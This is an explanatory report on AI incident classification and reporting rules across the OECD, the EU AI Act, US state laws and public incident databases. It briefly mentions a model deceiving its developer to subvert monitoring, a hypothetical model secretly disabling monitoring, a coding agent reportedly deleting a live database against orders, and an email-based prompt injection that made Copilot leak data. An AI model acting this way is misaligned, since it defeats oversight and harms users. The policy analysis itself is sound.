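# How competing incident classification schemes shape cross-border AI incident response

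## What incident schemes classify, and how a report crosses a border

An AI incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system leads to harm, as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian or a chatbot encourages a user to hurt himself. Legislatures, regulators, universities and volunteer groups have written rules for recording such events. These rules differ on what counts as an incident, how to classify it and how to rate its severity, and the differences matter most when an incident affects several countries. This can easily happen with AI, because a developer in one country can change a product overnight for users in dozens of others. The authorities in those countries may then learn of a fault at different times, from different people and under different names.

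### Definition, taxonomy, severity scale, trigger

People use the word "classification" for four things. A definition is the rule for deciding whether an event counts as an incident. A taxonomy sorts incidents into categories, such as cause or kind of harm. A severity scale sorts them into ordered levels by how bad they are. A reporting trigger is the condition that obliges someone to tell an authority. A scheme may have only some of these. For example, the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that editors build mainly from news reports, has a definition and several taxonomies but cannot oblige anyone to report.

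Much of the confusion comes from terms that serve more than one of these purposes. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the definition of "serious incident" includes a severity threshold, and an event that meets the definition triggers a duty to report. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) also mixes purposes when it lists "hazard, incident, serious incident, accident, catastrophe" as one possible severity scale. A hazard differs from an incident because the harm has not happened, regardless of how large it could be, so such a scale would rank a hazard that could kill thousands below an incident that bruised one person.

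Countries may not need to agree on all four. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that conflicting definitions cause friction, because legal definitions determine who has which obligations and somebody must eventually reconcile them. Several taxonomies can coexist, since a taxonomy of causes and a taxonomy of harms serve different purposes. This distinction between definitions and taxonomies is useful but doesn't always hold. The EU AI Act sets a shorter reporting deadline for some kinds of harm than for others, so under that law the category assigned to an incident can affect how soon it must be reported.

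### The OECD's definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has tried to supply a common vocabulary. As a first step, *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) collected definitions from technical standards and laws in other fields, and found the same words meaning different things. In EU civil aviation, a "serious incident" is a near miss, an event with a high probability of an accident. In the EU's rules on medical devices, the phrase covers events that led, or might have led, to death or serious illness. An aviation inspector and a medical-device inspector could therefore reasonably interpret a notice of a "serious incident" differently. On the international scale for nuclear events, "incident" covers the levels up to 3 and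 "accident" begins at level 4.

The OECD's experts first drafted four levels of severity: hazard, near miss, incident and severe incident. Perset and colleagues illustrate the first three with a self-driving car. A car model on sale with a known defect is a hazard. If the car runs through an intersection and hits nobody, the event is a near miss, and if it does identifiable harm, the event is an incident. The experts later folded near misses into hazards because they saw no objective way to tell when a hazard had come close enough to causing harm. Under the draft, an event was a near miss only if circumstance, rather than a safety measure, prevented the harm, and establishing this could take an investigation longer than any reporting deadline.

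Perset and Aranda published their definitions in 2024, after the OECD had reviewed more than 30 frameworks and laws, and kept the merged version. They define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm. A serious AI incident meets a higher threshold of harm.

| Kind of harm | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
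|---|---|---|
| Health | Any injury or damage to health | Death, or serious damage to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its running | Disruption both serious and irreversible |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | A serious violation or breach |
| Property, communities, environment | Any harm | Serious harm |

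An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident but has not yet done so. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or an AI disaster. The OECD uses "AI disaster" to mean a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

The four harms are broader than their names suggest. Health includes mental health, rights include protection from hate speech and disinformation, and property includes purely financial loss. Deliberate misuse counts as well as malfunction. Training that infringes copyright can be an incident even before the model is released. Several small incidents can together count as a serious one.

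Two governments could still apply the text faithfully and file the same event under different headings. Election interference, for example, belongs under infrastructure in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, and under harm to communities elsewhere. A larger problem is that Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to define "serious", so two countries can both adopt the phrase "serious AI incident" and disagree about the threshold. Perset and Aranda wanted flexibility as well as interoperability, and countries might have refused a tighter text.

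### One event, followed from detection to escalation

An invented case shows where each of these rules applies. A Canadian company sells an AI assistant that helps hospital pharmacists calculate doses. One night the company ships a faulty update to all its customers. The next morning the assistant tells a pharmacist in Lisbon to dispense ten times the right amount of a blood thinner. She notices the error and corrects the order, so the patient gets the right dose.

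Somebody first has to detect the fault. AI companies run automated filters on their systems' inputs and outputs, but these are largely meant to catch harmful or forbidden content. A wrong dose looks much like a right one, so the pharmacist is more likely to notice it. In one study of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents (cited in Sidhu et al.). If the hospital's form has a box only for patients who came to harm, the pharmacist has nothing to tick and the event may go unrecorded. AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

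Under the OECD's definitions, the Lisbon event is a serious hazard, because a tenfold overdose can kill. AIID also accepts near harm, so it could list the event as an incident. If the Portuguese authorities regard the assistant as a medical device, the event could be a "serious incident", because it might have led to a death. These classifications differ even though nobody disputes the facts. Severity ratings would differ too. A scale from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Perset and colleagues describe, rates a case as "severe" whether a few people were killed or almost killed. A scale of realised harm would put the Lisbon event close to zero.

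The label then determines whether anyone must report the event. A hazard does not meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which generally requires that harm has occurred, so reporting it as a hazard is voluntary. If the pharmacist had missed the error and the patient had died, the same fault would be the kind of event that the Act requires to be reported within days. The hospital knows about one bad recommendation but not which other hospitals received the update. The company knows which hospitals received it but may not know that it is faulty, so a foreign authority would need information from both.

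An authority that receives the report has to triage it, deciding which reports get attention first and from whom. Near misses make this harder because there are so many of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm and fewer than 1% had caused major harm. An official who reads the gravest cases first may not reach the Lisbon report for weeks. Filing by harm would put the report among medication errors, most of them human, while filing by cause would group it with any others traced to the same update, and three such reports from three cities would look like a pattern. Sidhu and colleagues note that the field has no standard classification for this work, which limits how far one authority's triage can be compared with another's.

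The last step is escalation, when a case passes from national handling to other governments or to an international body. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a sequence of eight criteria for it. An assessor discards events that AI did not help to cause, or that lie outside the scheme's scope. A short list of events goes straight to escalation whether or not anyone has come to harm:

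- an AI system's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- loss of control by the developer

For everything else, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and rates the harm on a five-level scale. The assessor also considers whether containment needs joint action by several countries and whether permanent damage in one country would affect others. Finally, the assessor checks whether a near miss has exposed a fault that affects other systems or jurisdictions. The outcome of each case is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) or "discard".

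The Lisbon event would probably be classed as an alert under the near-miss criterion. It would be an escalation if it had caused deaths in three countries and no single authority could contain the fault. If the hospital had written "medication error" and left out the assistant, an assessor would discard the report at the first gate, and hospitals in other countries would keep using the faulty update. Gomez and colleagues argue more generally that triggers depend on definitions, and definitions depend on what someone can observe, so a gap early in the chain affects every later step. Improving the escalation threshold therefore does not help when no one has recorded the event.

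Other industries move reports upward in this way. Wei and Heim describe a pesticide reporting system in which reports go from local to national level and beyond, with lower levels passing on only what others can use. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally expects a country to have its own national system before joining the agency's international one. If AI followed that model, governments without a national scheme would have little to send and perhaps no office to receive other countries' reports.

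### What a scheme is for

Some of these differences come from sloppy drafting that a committee could fix, but schemes also differ because their designers want different things from a report. Wei and Heim give the most systematic account of the choices involved. They identify seven dimensions along which reporting systems vary, based on the literature on incident reporting and case studies of nine safety-critical industries in the United States.

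| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near miss, harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, mandatory |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential, anonymous |
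| Action after the report | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

The goal tends to determine the other six. A system for learning benefits from reports of near misses, which are plentiful, and from reporters who do not fear punishment. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. A system for accountability usually needs a legal duty, a regulator and a harm to answer for. Such systems can work. Compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Systems that pursue both goals are rare, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer its near misses. A narrow legal definition and a broad database definition can therefore each suit its purpose.

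A third purpose is emergency response, which is the most urgent when an event is still spreading across borders. A rough report today is far more useful to a responder than a complete one next month. Wei and Heim recognise this purpose but set it aside because it calls for sharply different designs. In the OECD's later work on a shared reporting format, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) offers 29 criteria for describing an event but no guidance on what to do after it. Much of the best work on classification concerns reports that people will study later.

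The main approaches tend to serve different purposes. Laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 serve accountability and mostly require a report only after serious harm has occurred. Public databases such as AIID and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which gathers news reports automatically, record harm and near harm so that others can learn from them. Cybersecurity schemes are closest to emergency response, with established channels for disclosing vulnerabilities and passing warnings between companies. Aviation schemes investigate close calls as well as crashes, to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame.

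## Laws that require a report once serious harm has occurred

Most laws on AI incidents list a few grave outcomes, such as a death or a billion dollars of damage. When an AI system helps to cause one of them, the company behind it must tell an authority within a set time. It usually doesn't have to report milder harm or close calls. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws of this kind. Their lists overlap only partly, so a company may owe a report under EU law but not under California law, or the reverse.

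### The case for a short list

A company can generally tell whether someone has died, but it is much harder to determine whether someone nearly died, which is why the OECD's experts dropped near misses as a separate category. Fines as large as those in Illinois would be hard to defend if a careful company could not tell when it had to report. A developer there can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a vendor's fact sheet.

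Legislators also wanted to spare small firms. The opening findings of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), include the aim of alerting the public to serious risks "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Supporters quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis stressed that developers would have to report only "certain, carefully defined critical safety incidents".

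The European Commission is more concerned about the number of reports. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* defends the focus on serious incidents as an "important filtering function", because authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action. If major harm is as rare among AI incidents as in the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, requiring reports only after such harm would spare an authority about 99 reports in 100.

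This is a strong argument for a small office, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's first stated aim for the same duty, an early warning system that reveals harmful patterns. A report after a death comes too late to protect the first victim, though it may still come early enough to protect people in other countries where the same system runs.

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving the system, causes any of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

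- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU list is close to the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, but it leaves out harm to communities and does not use the word "serious" in its item on rights.

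Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which contains the main duty to report, applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and only if the system is "high-risk". High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products, such as toys and lifts, and AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. It must do so no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died.

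The reporting deadline falls to two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement". A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states, for example in at least two besides the one where it began. Under the Commission's draft, the breach must also qualify as a serious incident. This provision is unusual among AI incident laws because it shortens the deadline when an incident crosses borders.

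Reports go to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on sale) in the country where the incident occurred. That authority must notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days. The provider must investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes until it has told the authorities. In the Commission's draft, software updates and changes to log files can count as alterations. A company with a faulty update in thirty countries would therefore have to inform the authorities before shipping the fix, but the Act doesn't require it to wait for their permission.

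Two exceptions narrow the duty. Providers of systems for sensitive uses report only rights infringements under Article 73 if another EU law already gives them equivalent reporting duties, and the same limit applies to AI in medical devices. If the Lisbon patient had died of the overdose and the dosing assistant is a medical device, the company would have had to report the death under the medical device rules but not under Article 73. If the assistant is not a medical device, it is probably not high-risk either, since the Act's list of sensitive uses does not include calculating doses. Either way, an official who searched only the AI Act reports would probably not find the case.

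A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Under Article 55, their providers must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Act sets no deadline in days. It also defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, so the Commission has explained in separate guidelines how the term applies to models. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The Commission has also published a reporting template, and the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

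This second route is already in use. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider this breach reportable but doubt that every future case would be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

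### The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73

The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to explain how Article 73 works. The Commission missed that date, published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version, so companies are still working from a draft in which some examples are blank.

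The draft is most useful on indirect causation. An incident counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in its concrete form without it, even if a human decision comes in between. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly caused the harm. The same holds when a bank refuses a loan because an AI system wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable.

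The Commission excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors but includes harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The two are hard to tell apart. For example, a doctor who accepts a system's wrong reading without checking it has made an error, but any designer of such a system should expect some doctors to do this.

The Commission's draft covers fewer rights infringements than the Act does. Article 3(49) covers any infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Read literally, that could include a hiring tool rejecting one applicant because of her ethnicity. The draft would require a report only for infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". This would keep the number of reports down, but a court could still read the Act literally.

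The Commission has more difficulty with overlapping duties, because several EU laws on cybersecurity and resilience, including NIS2, already require operators of essential services to report disruptions. In those sectors, its draft limits AI Act reports to rights infringements. For example, if an AI system that decides where to cut the power during a shortage systematically chooses poor districts, the discrimination belongs in an AI Act report and the disruption falls under the other laws.

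Earlier in the same draft, however, the Commission tells AI providers to treat some infrastructure failures reported under NIS2 as serious incidents under the AI Act too, if the AI system caused them and the disruption is irreversible. The two passages are hard to reconcile. One possible reading is that Article 73 exempts only providers who are themselves subject to the other law, so an outside software supplier would still have to report. If the exemption is broader, the two-day deadline for infrastructure will seldom apply. The Commission has promised to clarify how the laws interact.

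### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed much of the AI Act but did not expressly postpone Article 73. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since 2 August 2026.

But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so a company can plausibly argue that the duty covers nobody yet. Most likely, Article 73 is in force but has little or no practical effect until the end of 2027. Even then, coverage will grow slowly, because systems already on the market will have to meet the high-risk requirements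 only if someone substantially modifies them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Article 55 duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change it.

The amendments also take some products out of the scheme. The Commission's draft lists machinery among the products whose AI systems fall under Article 73. The Omnibus has since moved the EU's machinery regulation to a part of the Act's annex that the Commission says Article 73 does not cover. If the Commission is right, an injury caused by an AI-controlled industrial machine would no longer require a report under the AI Act.

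A change in who receives reports may matter more for cross-border cases. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, as well as systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in either category report to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the provider's home country or in the country of its legal representative.

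For example, a company with its representative in Dublin might make an ambulance-dispatch tool that runs on the company's own model. If a patient in Lisbon dies after the tool sends the ambulance to the wrong address, the ordinary rule would require the company to report to the Portuguese authority. The new rule instead requires it to report to the AI Office, which must inform the Irish authority. The amended article does not require the AI Office to inform the Portuguese authority, although the office could choose to do so.

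### California, New York and Illinois

The American laws cover far fewer companies. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, as Sidhu and colleagues note. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes much the same four categories in Illinois's SB 315. In California's wording, they are:

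1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

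A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
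- evaded the control of its developer or user

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315 Engrossed* has the same two figures. An earlier version of the RAISE Act set the bar at 100 people.

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report it to California under the first category until someone was hurt. Under the criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose, the same theft would be reported straight to other governments.

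California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. New York allows 72 hours, which can begin once the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours from that point, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

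| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Authority where the incident occurred; AI Office for systems it supervises | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | August 2026, but high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
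| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Cal OES | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | January 2027 |

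California and New York require the same contents in a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the same contents for Illinois. A first report is therefore quick to write, but a developer can complete it without naming the places where people were harmed or the countries where the model is available.

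The public may also submit reports but may not see developers' reports, which California and New York exempt from their public records laws. Neither state requires anyone to warn another country. California officials may forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York officials may send one to "other governmental entities", which could perhaps include a foreign regulator.

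Two hypothetical cases show how far the European and American lists differ. In the first, a frontier developer's hiring tool rejects thousands of applicants in four EU countries and California because of their ethnicity. Once the high-risk rules apply, the EU would require a report within two days, but the three American states would not require one because their lists don't include discrimination. In the second, a model secretly disables its developer's monitoring during ordinary internal work, and nobody is hurt. If this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it to California within 15 days. Under the wording of Article 3(49), it would not be a serious incident in the EU until it led to one of the four harms.

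### China and South Korea

Wei and Heim counted China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, shortly before California passed SB 53. China's place in this group depends on whether illegal content counts as an incident. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers that discover illegal content to stop it and report it to the authorities, even if no one has been harmed. A list of harm-based laws could therefore reasonably leave China out.

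South Korea's AI Basic Act, as first passed, requires developers of very large models to maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. This is closer to a duty to prepare for incidents than a duty to report each one by a deadline.

### Whether anyone can measure the thresholds

The certainty that supporters promise depends on words like "serious", which many companies find unclear. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of terms that the AI Act leaves undefined or vague. Another early analysis, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, asks how authorities can assess the threshold uniformly when the whole reporting process depends on it.

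The Commission's draft clarifies part of this. Harm to health can be serious if it puts someone in hospital or prolongs a stay there, which officials in different member states can check. Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The property test is precise but a little odd, since a broken cheap vase would meet it. The Commission therefore adds that assessors should generally consider the scale and monetary value of the harm, which reintroduces some vagueness.

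The infrastructure condition is harder to apply because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission's draft guidance counts "disruption in social and economic activities" as serious, which might include a morning of train delays. Its examples of irreversibility are much more demanding, and include contaminated water, records that nobody can restore, and a substation that takes years to replace. A week-long blackout might not qualify if engineers repaired everything afterwards. Article 73's shortest deadline, two days, therefore applies to the condition that may take longest to establish. The Commission says that a provider who is still unsure after two days should send an incomplete first report. This is sensible, but it gives up some of the filtering that the threshold was meant to provide.

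The American figures look firmer, and the threshold of 50 casualties is easy to apply. But estimating property damage can take months, and in California a developer could argue that it had not "discovered" a billion-dollar incident until the estimate arrived. The reasonable-belief standard in New York and Illinois leaves less room for that argument. The fourth category has no numerical test for whether deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to judge this for its own model.

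Another complaint is that SB 53's threshold is too high. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the definition of catastrophic risk covers only specific kinds of risk and only very large harms. Supporters could fairly answer that SB 53 aims at catastrophes and leaves ordinary harm to other laws, but this means authorities elsewhere can learn little from California about ordinary faults in widely used products.

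### Harm from several systems or many small events

Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunctioning of "an AI system", and the Commission's draft mostly uses the singular too. The OECD's definition covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems". The Commission quotes this wording in a footnote but does not adopt it.

The difference matters when systems interact. Two automated systems that manage electricity demand might each work as intended and still overload a grid by reacting to each other. Neither has malfunctioned in the draft's sense, and each maker can blame the other. The causation test partly addresses this, since each system could count as a cause if the overload would not have happened without it. The test works less well when either system alone would have caused the overload, because it would then have happened without the other. Article 72 of the Act goes a little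 further by requiring providers to analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems where relevant, so they should at least be collecting some of the evidence.

Repeated harm raises a similar problem. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The American laws require the 50 casualties or the $1 billion to arise from a "single incident", so a model that contributed to one death a week in different cities might never reach the casualty threshold.

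The EU is better placed here. Each death linked to a high-risk system could be reportable on its own, unless an exception applied, and national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident they learn of. Commission officials could then notice that reports from Lisbon, Helsinki and Athens concern the same product. They would be much less likely to notice a fault that did minor harm to thousands of people, because no single case would require a report.

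## Public databases that record harm and near harm

A fault that does minor harm to thousands of people can still appear in a public database, because the databases have a much lower threshold than the laws do. Their builders would rather record too many events and sort them later than miss a pattern. AIID's editors, for example, may accept a defective court filing that a lawyer later corrected, or a collision that someone narrowly avoided.

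### The case for recording widely

A database entry carries no penalty, unlike a breach of a reporting law, so editors can accept unproven claims. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes AIID as a record of publicly documented allegations and tells editors to write "reportedly" or "allegedly" where facts are disputed. A regulator in one country can therefore read about a suspected fault while a court in another is still deciding who caused it. However, some entries will be wrong, and editors may have to reclassify or remove an entry if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved.

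The builders also doubt that each incident has one correct classification. When AIID launched its first taxonomy, McGregor wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (2021) that "reasonable parties will have well-founded reasons" for classifying an incident differently. AIID therefore collects several reports of the same event and lets outside groups label it with their own taxonomies. However, under the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), a new taxonomy should not largely duplicate an existing one, and its definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes.

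### How five databases find and admit events

Three general collections overlap considerably. AIID relies on contributors, while the OECD's AIM relies on an automated news feed. The AIAAIC Repository is a crowdsourced collection of "incidents and controversies" involving AI, algorithms and automation. Two other projects are more specialised. The MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels AIID's entries, and the Agent Incident Registry (AIR) covers AI agents, which can take actions such as deleting files or sending emails.

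| Database | Where entries come from | What qualifies | What counts as one entry | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Contributors, who submit mostly news articles | Alleged harm or near harm in a specific event | One event, with all reports about it | Optional outside taxonomies |
| AIM | Automated news feed | Incidents and hazards as the OECD defines them | A cluster of similar news stories | Harm type, severity, country, people affected |
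| AIAAIC | Public sources, through volunteers | Incidents and controversies | One incident or controversy | Sector, technology, purpose, ethical issues, harms, responses |
| MIT tracker | AIID | Whatever AIID has admitted | Same as AIID | Cause, area of risk, severity, EU AI Act risk level |
| AIR | 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and other databases | Events involving agents, including attacks that researchers have only demonstrated | One event, campaign or vulnerability | Who acted, how the event became public, whether harm occurred |

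AIID's editors ask whether a submission describes a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped to cause the event, whether there was harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. This test is close to the European Commission's test for indirect causes.

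AIID counts an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. The OECD's experts abandoned a similar test because they found it too hard to apply. AIID's editors can apply theirs more easily because they face no legal deadline and can correct an entry later.

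The test is still hard to apply. Atherton and McGregor say that an AI system can include human operators and organisational workflows. In the invented Lisbon case, the pharmacist's correction looks like an outside intervention, but if the hospital requires a pharmacist to check every dose, an editor could reasonably treat her check as a safeguard that worked and leave the event out. AIID also depends on public documents, so someone would first have to publish an account of the event.

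Reports that describe a danger but no specific event go into a separate category called "issues", which roughly matches the OECD's hazards. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of research showing that small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software. The paper also introduced "variants", which are new incidents that involve the same system as an earlier one and have a similar cause and harm.

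AIM replaces most of this editing with software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the process, which runs every day:

1. A news-monitoring platform scans more than 150,000 articles and groups those about the same happening into an "event".
2. AIM takes the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using a summary of each.
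3. The models classify every article in the event separately, from its text. The event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and assigns the harm type, severity and country, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
5. The software finds the ten most similar summaries already in AIM, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

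The third step is a majority vote. If a model first labels an event an incident, but two of its three articles read as hazards, AIM lists the event as a hazard. This can correct a misleading summary, but it gives an article about an injury the same weight as a comment piece about what might happen next. AIM could therefore list a real injury as a hazard because of how newspapers covered it. Under the OECD's own definition, one reliable account of harm should be enough to make the event an incident.

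AIAAIC has the broadest scope because it includes controversies that involve no harm. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analyzes 202 AIAAIC entries, including one about a video-conferencing company whose new terms of service confused users about whether it would train AI on their data. AIID's editors would probably leave this case out. The study found that AIAAIC contained most of the incidents in AIID and AIM, but its terminology was inconsistent because so many people contribute.

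The MIT tracker uses a language model to read and label AIID's reports, and does not collect events itself (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, 35% of the incidents involve systems that the EU AI Act would treat as high-risk, and 3% involve uses that it would prohibit. If these labels are roughly right, most incidents in AIID fall outside the Act's main reporting duty, regardless of how much harm they did. The labels need more checking, because the comparison with human reviewers described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) covered only ten incidents.

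AIR has the strictest rules on evidence. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, started with 602 candidates and merged duplicates to leave 487 records. Each record needs a retrievable source and a word-for-word supporting quotation. They also separate harm that occurred from harm that someone showed to be possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. AIR counts this as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. AIR lists this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

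The three databases would treat the Copilot flaw differently. AIID would classify it as an issue unless an attacker had used it against a real target. AIM could list it as a hazard if newspapers covered it. The MIT tracker labels only AIID's incidents, so it would omit the flaw. Someone who searched only one database could find the flaw recorded, or could find no entry and conclude that nothing had happened.

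### Four taxonomies applied to one arrest

AIID's entry 72 concerns a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated the phrase into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Researchers have developed several taxonomies for cases like this, each for a different purpose.

The harm taxonomy from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes what happened to the victims. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that it separates tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. The taxonomy also distinguishes harm events from near misses and issues.

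The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers the technical causes of incidents. An annotator records what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". Pittaras and McGregor use the Facebook arrest as their worked example in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*.

MIT has two taxonomies. The causal one records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks into seven areas:

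- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

| Taxonomy | What it describes | Labels for the arrest |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Harm | Harm event, probably intangible (violation of rights) |
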